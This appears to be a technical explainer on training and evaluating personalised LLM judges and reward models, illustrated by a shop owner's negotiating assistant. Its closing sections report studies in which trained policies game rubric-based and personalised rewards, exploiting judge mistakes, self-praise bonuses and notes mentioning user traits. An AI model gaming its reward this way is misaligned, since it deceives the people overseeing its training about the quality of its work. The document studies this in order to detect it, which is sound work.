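A quality missing from the list gets no weight. A judge asked for an overall verdict might notice that a $915 deal requires payment on delivery, but a judge asked only about price, goodwill and speed can't report it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of rubric-based judging, warns that naming what a judge should look at also lets it ignore everything else. Automatically generated lists have gaps too: the qualities that Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted covered 14% to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6% among chatbot answers. Some of the remaining variation probably matters to people's preferences, though much of it may not.

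The owner can look for missing qualities by reading the pairs where the formula contradicts their choice. If the reason for the choice isn't on the list, the owner can add it and ask the judge only about that quality for the stored pairs. A catch-all question such as "Is anything else unusual about either deal?" can flag cases for the owner to read.

The judge's default can also affect how it assesses each quality. When judges in the *JudgeProfile* study chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer and 68.4% on the quality of the strategy. A judge may call an answer more correct because it already prefers it, or prefer it because it looks more correct, and these figures can't separate the two. Judges also tended to agree less on the attributes that best predicted their verdicts. Agreement averaged 76.8% for the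 most predictive quarter of attributes and 87.1% for the least predictive quarter.

"Which assistant used the better strategy?" is therefore a bad question for the shop owner, because the judge may answer it by looking for the lower price. Giving that answer a weight of 0.7 would bring back the default. "Which assistant gave a reason for more of its counter-offers?" leaves the judge much less room to rely on price.

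Concrete questions don't rule out the spillover between criteria mentioned earlier, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in scores for separate traits of student essays, with higher values meaning more spillover. On one set of essays, the values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 for language models and were 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On the other set, two models fell between the two human raters, and the rest were no higher than the lower of the two. Language-model judges thus seem to separate qualities at least as well as some people do, but not perfectly.

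Finally, fixed weights can't represent preferences that change with context. Suppose the owner wants warm messages unless the supplier delivered the last batch late, and firm ones if it did. Two pairs of negotiations can have the same differences in price, warmth and speed even though only one involves a late delivery. The formula produces the same verdict for both, so it gets one wrong whatever the weights are. Cao and colleagues suggest that such context-dependent trade-offs may explain why fine-tuning on all the labels beat weights on three of four judges.

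For a single exception, the owner can keep two sets of weights and have a program choose between them by checking the delivery date. Each new exception needs its own check and enough labelled pairs to test it, so this becomes impractical for a user whose standard is mostly exceptions.

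## Training a judge on the user's own labels

Fixed weights don't work for a user whose standard is mostly exceptions. Training can avoid this limit because a judge with millions of adjustable parameters can learn such exceptions. For example, it can learn that the user prefers the opposite kind of message when a delivery is late. But one user rarely has enough labels to train it.

### Why one user's labels aren't enough

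According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a reward model usually needs thousands of comparisons or more. The number of weights being trained explains why. The lightest kind of training adjusts only the component that turns the language model's final internal state into a reward. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that state is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the component has 4,096 weights. If the owner has fewer labelled pairs than that, and no pair is redundant, some setting of the weights fits every label exactly, even if the labels were chosen by coin toss. With 200 labels, a perfect score on the training pairs is therefore no evidence of how the judge will treat the next deal.

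This fits the *JudgeProfile* result that fine-tuning did worse than fitted weights when labels were few. The usual remedy is to train the model on other users' labels too. The model learns from them which differences between outcomes people care about, so the new user's labels are needed only to estimate where that user stands on those differences.

### Learning people by name

The simplest way to pool labels is to tell the model whose label it is predicting. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individual annotators rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They compared four inputs: the text alone, the text with an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and the text with both the ID number and the demographics.

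On new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, demographics improved the predictions a little and identity numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using identity numbers alone. Four of the five tasks had only about 29 to 35 training labels per annotator (safety had 244). The model could learn from so few because it also trained on hundreds of other people's labels. Identity numbers helped most on texts the annotators disagreed about, which is where a user with an atypical goal needs help.

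All of these gains disappeared with annotators who were absent from training. That was inevitable for identity numbers, since the model had learned nothing about the new ones, but demographics should still have helped if the model had learned how groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model had instead used demographics to identify individuals. In the tests on annotators seen in training, demographics mainly helped with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

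Such a model could therefore learn the shop owner's preferences only if its developer added the owner's labels to the training data and retrained it. The methods below avoid retraining by inferring a new user's preferences from a few of that user's comparisons.

### A learned vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, gave the reward model a second input, a list of numbers z that stands for the user. The reward becomes r(s, z), where s is the outcome. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in z mean. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution q over possible values of z. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

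E_q[log P(user's choice | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | user's labels) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards values of z that predict the user's choices. The second penalises the distance between q and a fixed prior distribution p(z), which is the same for everyone. This penalty discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a handful of labels, so a user whose labels provide little information gets a z close to everyone else's. The only extra data needed is a record of which labels came from the same person.

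Poddar and colleagues reported that variational preference learning improved on existing methods by 10% to 25% on language data. In later tests by two other groups, it scored 0.1 to 3.7 points below an unpersonalised reward model for new users drawn from two sets of real people's labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* attributes this to posterior collapse. When labels are scarce, the penalty dominates training, the encoder gives nearly every user the same distribution, and the reward model learns to ignore z.

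### A mix of shared rewards

Reward factorisation limits what the new user's labels have to determine. It learns a small set of reward functions φ₁, …, φ_K that all users share, and gives user i a reward of

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_iK φ_K(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the response. This is the weighted formula from the previous section, except that the model learns the qualities from other people's labels and nobody has to list them.

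To learn them, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* arranges the training labels in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that account for most of the grid, much as film recommenders do with ratings. Training on the Bradley–Terry formula then refines these patterns. For a new user, the shared functions stay fixed and only the weights λ are fitted, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

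The method also chooses what to ask. It generates a pair of responses that differ along the combination of weights that the user's answers have so far revealed least about. If the shop owner's answers had shown how they weigh price against goodwill, but both responses in every pair had taken equally long, the next pair would differ in speed. The method needs 10 to 20 answers. In a test, real users preferred the resulting responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

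This approach wrongly treats an estimate from three answers as equally reliable as one from thirty. The variational version in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* represents the user as a distribution, with a centre and a spread. Each labelled pair yields its own estimate, and the method averages these, giving more weight to the more certain ones. It then measures the distance from the user's distribution to each of the K shared ones and converts the distances into positive weights that add up to 1. If the shared functions disagree about a pair, the method lowers the judge's confidence by replacing a lead of μ with μ/√(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the weighted variance of their verdicts. A lead of 2 normally means a probability of 88%, but a variance of 4 cuts it to 78%. On PRISM, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 8.4 points to 2.7, so an owner could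 more safely use such a judge's confidence to decide which deals to check by hand.

### A shared starting point

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted mix but focuses on the starting point for fitting. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, repeats two training loops to search for initial weights w₀ that need only a small adjustment to suit almost any user.

1. In the inner loop, the method takes a training user, starts from w₀ and adjusts the weights on a tenth of that user's labels: w_i = w₀ − α∇L_i(w₀). Here L_i measures how badly the weights fit the user's choices, ∇L_i is the direction in which the misfit grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step.
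2. In the outer loop, the method tests w_i on the user's other labels. It then changes w₀ and the shared reward functions so that the adjusted weights would have done better.

The outer loop evaluates w₀ by how well it works as a starting point, not by how well w₀ itself suits people. Adapting to a new user then requires only the inner loop.

Cai and colleagues tested this on two sets of real people's labels. PRISM provided 1,287 people with about six dialogues each, half for adapting and half for testing. Reddit TLDR, in which annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts, provided 40 people, and each new annotator supplied 50 pairs. Personalisation improved accuracy on new PRISM users only with the shared start. Accuracy was 64.9% with the shared start, 64.2% for a model with no personalisation, and 63.1% when the researchers fitted each user's weights separately.

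The outer loop gives more weight to users whose labels are harder to fit. It multiplies each user's loss L by sigmoid((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold set at the median loss and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around τ. A user's loss may be high because they want something unusual or because they label inconsistently, and the formula increases their weight in either case.

### Weights that change as the judge reads

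The small reward models that Wang and colleagues tested used the comparisons in their prompts, but reversing the labels on those comparisons seldom changed a verdict. Their alternative, P-TTT (preference-aligned test-time training), writes each comparison directly into some of the model's parameters. The developers call these parameters fast weights, because they change for each user while the rest of the model stays the same. For each labelled pair, the update is

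W ← W + ηv(k⁺)ᵀ − ηv(k⁻)ᵀ.

- W is a matrix of weights inside one of the model's layers. It takes in a list of numbers k, which describes the text so far, and passes on Wk.
- k⁺ is that list at the last word of the answer the user chose, and k⁻ is the list at the last word of the rejected answer. Each summarises a whole answer.
- v is a direction in the layer's output associated with higher reward. The model computes it from the weights of its reward component.
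- η is the step size, 0.5 in the experiments.
- The superscript T lays a list on its side, so that v(k⁺)ᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W. Applied to a new list k, it gives v multiplied by the similarity of k to k⁺ (their dot product).

The update therefore changes the layer's output for a new answer by ηv(k⁺·k − k⁻·k). If the new answer resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, the output moves in the direction of higher reward, and otherwise it moves the other way. The update is a gradient descent step on the loss v·Wk⁻ − v·Wk⁺, which is low when the chosen answer points further along v than the rejected one does. The gradient of this loss with respect to W is v(k⁻)ᵀ − v(k⁺)ᵀ. Because this form is simple, the model can apply the update while reading the examples, in a single forward pass, without the compute-intensive backward pass of ordinary training.

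A toy example with two-number lists shows the arithmetic. Suppose the owner's chosen deal has k⁺ = (1, 3) and the rejected one has k⁻ = (3, 1), so the difference is (−2, 2). Two new deals, X and Y, have lists (3, 2) and (2, 3). Their dot products with the difference are −2 and +2, so with η at 0.5 the update lowers X's reward by 1 and raises Y's by 1 (taking v to be worth one unit of reward). If X led by 3 under the shared weights, it now leads by 1. A second, similar pair would put Y ahead by 1.

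Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with one adapted layer, that reversing the user's labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻ and so reverses the whole adjustment. The verdict flips only if the adjustment outweighs the shared weights' original preference. In their reversal test, P-TTT changed 77.8% of the verdicts it should have changed, compared with 14.1% for examples in the prompt. After the adjustment, the prompt no longer needs to include the comparisons, which made scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with examples in the prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

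P-TTT would have difficulty learning the shop owner's goal, because its update only adds up differences. Suppose the numbers in k rise linearly with price. Choosing $920 over $870 contributes +50 and choosing $920 over $980 contributes −60, so the two labels nearly cancel. P-TTT can learn the goal only if k already contains something like the distance from a 60% share.

### Writing the user's rubric before scoring

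The methods so far produce a reward that the user can't read. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that uses three of a user's past comparisons to write a short persona and a weighted rubric, then scores the candidates by that rubric. It writes a new rubric for each request. When one person asked for music, the judge gave helpfulness a weight of 30 and factual accuracy 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it added a weight of 15 for openness to several viewpoints. A rubric like this could also make warm messages count for less after a late delivery, which fixed weights can't do.

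Training had three stages. The model was first trained to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, with bad ones filtered out. In the second stage, its reward combined the correctness of its verdict with another judge's score for how well the rubric covered the user's stated preferences. The third stage used a growing share of difficult cases.

When scoring, P-GenRM can generate several rubrics for the same user and average the scores. It can also score the candidates as similar users would. To find those users, it sorts users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences and finds the new user's nearest neighbours. The final score adds the user's own average to the neighbours' average, so the neighbours get the same total weight as the user, however many there are.

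### How much the labels add

The table compares each method's accuracy with that of an unpersonalised model from the same study. The studies filtered their data differently, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Method | Data | Labels per new user | Unpersonalised | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | PRISM (real) | varies, 3 to 19 in examples | 60.2% | 58.8% | −1.4 |
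| Variational reward factorisation | PRISM (real) | varies, 3 to 19 in examples | 60.2% | 61.6% | +1.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM (real) | about 3 dialogues | 64.2% | 64.9% | +0.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit TLDR (real) | 50 pairs | 67.8% | 69.0% | +1.2 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | PRISM (real) | 3 pairs | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | Chatbot Arena (real) | 3 pairs | 67.2% | 72.7% | +5.5 |
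| P-TTT, 0.5B | Helpful or honest (simulated) | 4 pairs | 49.9% | 75.4% | +25.5 |
| P-TTT, 0.5B | PersonalLLM (simulated) | 4 pairs | 48.8% | 61.3% | +12.4 |

(Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% and 69.6% for a version of their method that uses newer features than the unpersonalised model had, so part of that larger gain has nothing to do with personalisation.)

The large gains were all measured on simulated users. In the helpful-or-honest data, the same two perfectly consistent types of user appear in training and testing, so P-TTT only has to identify which of the two types a user is, which is much easier than learning a new standard. PersonalLLM's users are more varied, but each is a blend of the same ten reward models.

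The gains are small with real people, and P-GenRM's are the hardest to interpret. Unlike the unpersonalised model, it learned from o3 and writes out its reasoning before scoring, so some of the gain may not depend on the user. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena also changed unevenly with the number of labelled pairs per user, from 59.8% with one pair to 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes at least three choices to show a consistent pattern, but an eight-point jump with the third pair and no gain from the fourth looks too abrupt for that to be the whole explanation.

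The results with similar users are a better test of whether the user's own labels help. When P-GenRM used eight of these neighbours and none of the user's own comparisons, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, no better than the unpersonalised model on either, so the user's own labels clearly helped somewhat. Adding eight neighbours to sixteen of the user's own rubrics gave the best result (75.9% and 68.1%), but with sixteen neighbours accuracy dropped to 72.6% and 64.6%, presumably because more distant neighbours have less in common with the user.

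### When the borrowed knowledge is a default

Anything a model learns from many users can act as a new default. Most of these methods fall back on a default judge when the user's labels are uninformative. That judge comes from w₀ in Meta Reward Modeling, the shared W in P-TTT, and the prior over z in variational preference learning, all of which reflect the training population. Plain reward factorisation is an exception, because its penalty pulls the weights toward zero, where the judge has no preference.

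The pull toward the resting point can be strong. Cai and colleagues gave each new user only one update, with a step size of 0.001 or 0.005, so the weights probably stayed close to w₀. In the toy example above, a single label from the owner was not enough to overturn the shared preference for deal X.

More labels can overcome a pull, but they can't teach the judge a goal that no combination of its shared functions can express. In variational reward factorisation, the weights are positive and add up to 1. If every shared function scores the $870 deal above the $920 deal, every weighted average of them does too, whatever the owner's labels show. Meta Reward Modeling doesn't force its weights to be positive, but it uses only two shared functions, so it can represent a user's standard only by how it weights those two. Using more functions brought no noticeable improvement for the users in the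 test, but two may not be enough for someone whose goal neither function captures.

Removing the pull toward shared patterns can also make a model worse for new users. On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, plain reward factorisation scored 94.4% for users in its training data but 81.1% for new ones, below the unpersonalised model's 90.5% for new users. The variational version, which draws new users toward the shared patterns, scored 95.1%. The pull therefore helps on average, but these results don't show whether it helps the users who are furthest from the average.

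Few studies break their results down by user, but Cai and colleagues do. Among new PRISM users, average accuracy was 37.9% for the worst-served tenth, 43.9% for the worst-served fifth and 53.2% for the worst-served half. Random guessing would score 50%. Giving extra weight to hard-to-fit users raised the worst tenth's score by only 0.7 points, about as much as that score varied between runs.

However, the worst users were chosen by the same scores that are reported for them, so these figures suffer from the selection problem described earlier for departure items. Each person's score rests on about three dialogues. Suppose the judge had a true accuracy of 65% for everyone and was tested on ten independent pairs per person. By luck alone, the worst tenth of users would average 37%, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%, which almost exactly matches the published figures. Ten pairs per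 person is an assumption, and real users surely differ somewhat, but the results don't show that the judge does worse than chance for any group of PRISM users. Reddit TLDR is more informative because each person had nearly 1,900 test pairs, and Cai and colleagues mention scores below chance only for PRISM. A study could settle this by identifying the worst-served users on half of their test pairs and scoring them on the other half.

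Zhang and colleagues report results by cluster, which averages out some of the chance variation. P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across its 50 clusters, which contained between 18 and 930 test cases. Weighting every cluster equally gave an average of 65.2%, almost the same as the ordinary average of 65.3%. An unpersonalised reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 60.6% with equal weighting and 63.4% on the ordinary average, so only that model did noticeably worse on small clusters. This is the best evidence that personalisation helps less common users. But P-GenRM forms the clusters from its own inferences about each user, so if it wrongly classified someone as typical, their results would be hidden in a large cluster's average.

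Wang and colleagues tested P-TTT on 100 PersonalLLM users from the training data and 20 new ones, but report only the accuracy for all users combined.

Even separate scores for new users don't answer the question, because a new user isn't necessarily unusual. Cai and colleagues split one group of people at random, so each unusual user in the test half probably resembled someone in the training data. A direct test would remove every user of one kind from the training data, such as everyone who prefers honesty to helpfulness, then measure how many labels the model needs to serve such a user. No published study appears to have done this or to have reported departure accuracy for any of these methods.

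### Working with 20, 100 or 500 labels

The shop owner also lacks labels from similar users to draw on. The available models learned from people comparing chatbot answers and summaries, so their shared functions may not capture anything about a supplier's share of the gain. A developer with thousands of negotiating customers could train shared functions on those customers' labels. A single owner should compare any existing model with a prompted judge before choosing one.

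The owner sets aside a test set before fitting anything. Deals from the same batch should go on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would make the test too easy. The table assumes that the owner has deliberately looked for pairs that the default probably gets wrong, so that about half the labels are departure items. The margin is the 95% margin of error for a judge that gets half of the departure items right.

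| Labels | For fitting | Held out | Departure items held out | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | ±45 points |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 75 | ±12 points |

**With 20 labels**, the owner shouldn't train a judge from scratch. The ten fitting labels are better used as examples in a prompt, alongside a rubric. If a model like P-GenRM or P-TTT is available, the owner can try it with three or four of those labels. Five held-out departures can reveal only a gross failure. A judge that gets none of them right is almost certainly still following its default, but one that gets three right could be anywhere from poor to very good.

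**With 100 labels**, the owner can fit a few weights. The safest version uses a hand-written list of three to six qualities and pulls the weights toward the ones the owner has stated, so that when the labels give little evidence, the weights stay close to the owner's view and not the population's. To choose between lists, the owner splits the 60 fitting labels into five groups, fits on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. The owner uses the 40 held-out labels only after narrowing the choice to one candidate. If the candidates include a borrowed model, the comparison should also include its score with no labels from the owner, which shows how much of its accuracy comes from the population.

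**With 500 labels**, fine-tuning becomes worth trying. Holding out 150 pairs for testing leaves 350 for fitting. In the *JudgeProfile* tests, fitted weights did best with 256 labels and fine-tuning mostly did best with about 2,000, so either could do better with 350. The owner trains both on 280 of the 350, uses the other 70 to choose between them, and tests the chosen one once on the held-out pairs. Labelling 500 deals takes about two hours at 15 seconds each, and far longer if the owner has to read full transcripts.

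Two more checks take little compute at this size. Refitting on a hard bargainer's choices for the same deals should reverse the verdicts on which the two users differ. If it doesn't, the shared model is still determining those verdicts. Refitting on 90, 180 and then all 350 labels shows whether departure accuracy is still rising. If it has levelled off well below the owner's own consistency, more labels probably won't help, and the model more likely lacks some feature of the deals that the owner cares about.

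## Using the conditioned judge to train or select behaviour

In the tests so far, the judge scored deals chosen in advance. When its verdicts are used as a reward, they also affect which deals it sees next, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A judge that wrongly approves one deal in a hundred loses only one percentage point of accuracy on a test, but if the policy finds that kind of deal, it may soon produce little else. A policy can also exploit the judge's remaining pull toward the default, and a small model shows how large the effect is.

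### What a half-conditioned judge costs the user

Give each candidate deal two values. U is how good the deal is for the user, and D is how good it is by the default. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation ρ is −0.5, so deals that suit the user tend to look bad by the default. The judge's score mixes the two:

S = aU + (1 − a)D,

where a is the user's share. The correlation between the score and the user's value is

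r = (a + (1 − a)ρ) / √(a² + (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a)ρ).

A judge that averages the two values equally has r = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

Now the policy produces 16 candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With normal variables, a candidate whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected user value of r × s. The user's expected gain over a random candidate is therefore

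gain = r × 1.77,

which is 0.88 standard deviations for the equal mix. A judge that followed the user perfectly would gain the full 1.77. Changing the mix gives:

| User's share of the score | Correlation with user's value | Departure accuracy | User's gain from best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1.77 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 84% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 33% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0% | −0.50 | 0% | −0.88 |

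(Two normal variables with correlation r rank a random pair the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which gives the third column.)

Replacing a perfect judge with one that has 84% departure accuracy reduces the user's gain only slightly, but the next step down removes almost half the gain. A judge with 25% departure accuracy is better than the unconditioned judge but no more useful to this user than picking at random. Adding candidates is a poor way to make up the loss, since the equal mix would need almost 3,000 of them to match what a perfect judge achieves with 16.

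This imaginary user is more unusual than the shop owner. A correlation of −0.5 means that the user and the default disagree on two thirds of random pairs, while the owner disagreed with the default on one in five. The owner's rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, so even an unconditioned judge would get the owner 81% of the possible gain. But training can reduce this agreement, because it soon eliminates deals at $980, which both the owner and the default reject, and a larger share of the remaining choices are like $870 against $920.

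*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the best possible gain in reward can be written as a covariance under the policy before training, and that best-of-n selection comes close to this limit. It also shows that an inaccurate reward does more harm when the penalty for moving away from the original policy (the KL penalty) is weaker.

The small model is too optimistic in keeping r fixed however hard the system selects, which means more selection always helps if r is positive. In real training, the policy can reach outputs on which the judge is much less accurate than it was at the start.

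### Benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge produces a better policy. It used 2,830 questions from an online forum, each from a different user and paired with a rubric drawn from that user's account of what they needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the answers that followed the rubric about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others about 1.5. The scores were closer on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, where the answers that followed the rubric got 4.9 to 5.0 and the others got 4.3 to 4.7.

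No reward model or judge in the main test chose the right answer more than 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. These scores mostly reflect how the models judge by default, because they normally didn't see the user's history. When Gemini 3 Flash received the rubric, it got 98% to 99% right, which suggests that working out what the user wanted was harder than applying it. Adding the raw history to the prompt made general-purpose reward models less accurate, but a model that first turned the history into a rubric recovered the loss and often beat the original score.

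The researchers then used six of the reward models to improve a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each reward model either picked the best of 16 answers or supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. A larger model, given the user's rubric, scored the results from 0 to 1. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
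| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Two measures of how well the benchmark predicts these results seem to conflict. Spearman's correlation, which compares whole rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for training.

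The difference comes from how much weight each measure gives to first place. NDCG as used here gives the best model 63 points, the next 31, then 15, 7, 3 and 1, and divides each by a number that grows down the list. The benchmark put the right model first, which alone gives two thirds of the maximum score. If the other five had been in reverse order, NDCG would still have been 0.90. Spearman's correlation gives every position equal weight, so it is lower because the least accurate model on the benchmark produced the second-best policy both times. Without the winner, the correlation among the other five is slightly negative. Six models are also too few to establish a link, since Spearman's correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

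The link is probably weak because the benchmark's answers came from a strong model, while the reward models ranked the output of a tiny one. Accuracy on one kind of output may not carry over to another. The shop owner's test pairs have the same limitation once the policy starts to change.

Training was also riskier than selection. Best-of-16 beat the untrained policy with every reward model, but two of the six trained policies did worse than it. Training used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the policy near its starting point, whereas best-of-n only chooses among outputs sampled from the original policy. The owner can't use best-of-n on finished deals with a real supplier, because the supplier will only negotiate once, but can use it to choose between draft messages or between assistants in simulated negotiations.

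### Gains that may not depend on the user

Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM, the judge that writes a rubric for each user before scoring, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy's average rating for personalised quality rose from 2.95 to 3.32 out of 5 with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, and to 3.35 with reinforcement learning. Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters scored 3.16 and 3.21 without this training.

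GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers in place of the users. At least none of them had also supplied the reward. But the study didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 0.4-point gain came from knowing the user. Training on almost any decent reward might have improved the answers in general.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) shows how large that part could be. A language model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user, and several personalised reward models, including variational preference learning, each picked the best one. The picks were scored with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a text shares, in order, with what the user actually wrote. Replacing each user's fitted parameters or past choices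 with another user's changed the average score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, on scores of roughly 0.15 to 0.27.

So the part of each method meant to represent the user contributed almost nothing. The model had written all 64 candidates with the user's profile in its prompt, so they were already personalised before selection. The selectors had apparently learned things common to all users, such as how people write reviews. Word overlap is a crude measure of taste, and a test with less personalised candidates might have shown a larger effect. But anyone who saw only that these methods beat an ordinary reward model would have attributed the gain to personalisation.

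The same study found that ordinary reward models were poor at selecting among candidates here. With 64 candidates, the best of the four reward models achieved at most 23% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, and on long answers to questions its choices were no better than a single sample. In the small model, this share equals r, so r would be at most 0.23.

Swapping users' profiles can also show whether a model is personalising. *Customer-R1* (2025) trained a model to predict what individual online shoppers would do next, and shuffling the personas between shoppers cut its accuracy from 39.6% to 28.9%. This drop can overstate the benefit of personas, because a wrong persona may be worse than none. *Less Is Personal* (2026) addresses this by swapping in other users' records, matched for topic, length and relevance. It counts a benefit as user-specific only if the user's own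 profile beats both these records and an empty profile.

### How policies exploit rubrics and personalised rewards

Researchers have known for years that optimising an imperfect reward too hard makes the results worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces measurements of this effect back to work by Gao and colleagues on ordinary reward models, and finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Studies from 2026 show that written rubrics don't prevent it.

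In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, checking each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria, judging by the majority verdict of three stronger models. Among the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit during training, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. The policy was increasingly learning to get credit through the judge's mistakes. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

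The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. The owner's rubric makes the first mistake more likely, because its tone criterion requires the assistant to give a reason for each counter-offer and to make no threats. These should be two criteria.

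Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the run with the better judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults.

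This comparison can mislead a user with an atypical goal. Without the rubric, the judge isn't conditioned on that goal, so it would rate a $920 deal poorly even if the policy had exploited no gap in the rubric. Only the user can tell whether the judges disagree because the rubric has a gap or because the goal is unusual.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bias to the reward, similar to the default term in the small model. The reward was a normal judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. After training with the self-praise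 bonus, the policy scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

Personalised rewards create their own opportunities for reward hacking. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits. This raised its reward sharply with little real improvement, and the separate judge model also gave it undeserved high scores. A reward model that had to write a critique before scoring was harder to exploit. Cai and colleagues warn that personalised rewards may be especially easy to exploit because they are based on so little feedback.

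The closest evidence on defaults comes from product recommendations. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) used a scorer that clearly distinguished between users. When the scorer itself ranked a catalogue of beauty products, its first choices for the test users included 3,407 different products. But a policy trained on its scores recommended a much narrower set, and the study concludes that the policy exploits the part of the score that doesn't depend on the user. Random rewards and a simple rule did not cause this narrowing. Testing whether a judge follows the user is therefore not enough to show that a policy trained on its scores will do so too.

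### Checking the negotiating assistant during training

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before the policy can exploit them in training. The owner can do this by hand by writing a few deals that meet the rubric's wording but that the owner would hate. For example, if the rubric counts a deal as good when the supplier's closing messages show that it believes it came out ahead, the assistant could ask the supplier to say that. The rubric should therefore exclude closing messages that the assistant prompted.

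A program should still score the price, but this moves the risk to the scoring of tone and length. Once all the candidates for a prompt pass on price, only these two qualities make their rewards differ. The training algorithm divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so it magnifies even trivial differences. The policy may then learn stock phrases that the judge counts as reasons. Exploitation is likely to begin around the time candidates consistently pass on price, so the owner should watch most closely then.

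At four or five points during training, the owner labels pairs of deals from the current policy and finds the new departure items as before. New labels are needed because the old test pairs contain none of the tactics the policy has learned since. As the policy's deals become more alike, the owner's choices between them will become closer to random, so some pairs should compare a current deal with one from an earlier version of the policy. If the owner stops preferring the newer deals while the reward keeps rising, the policy is exploiting the judge.

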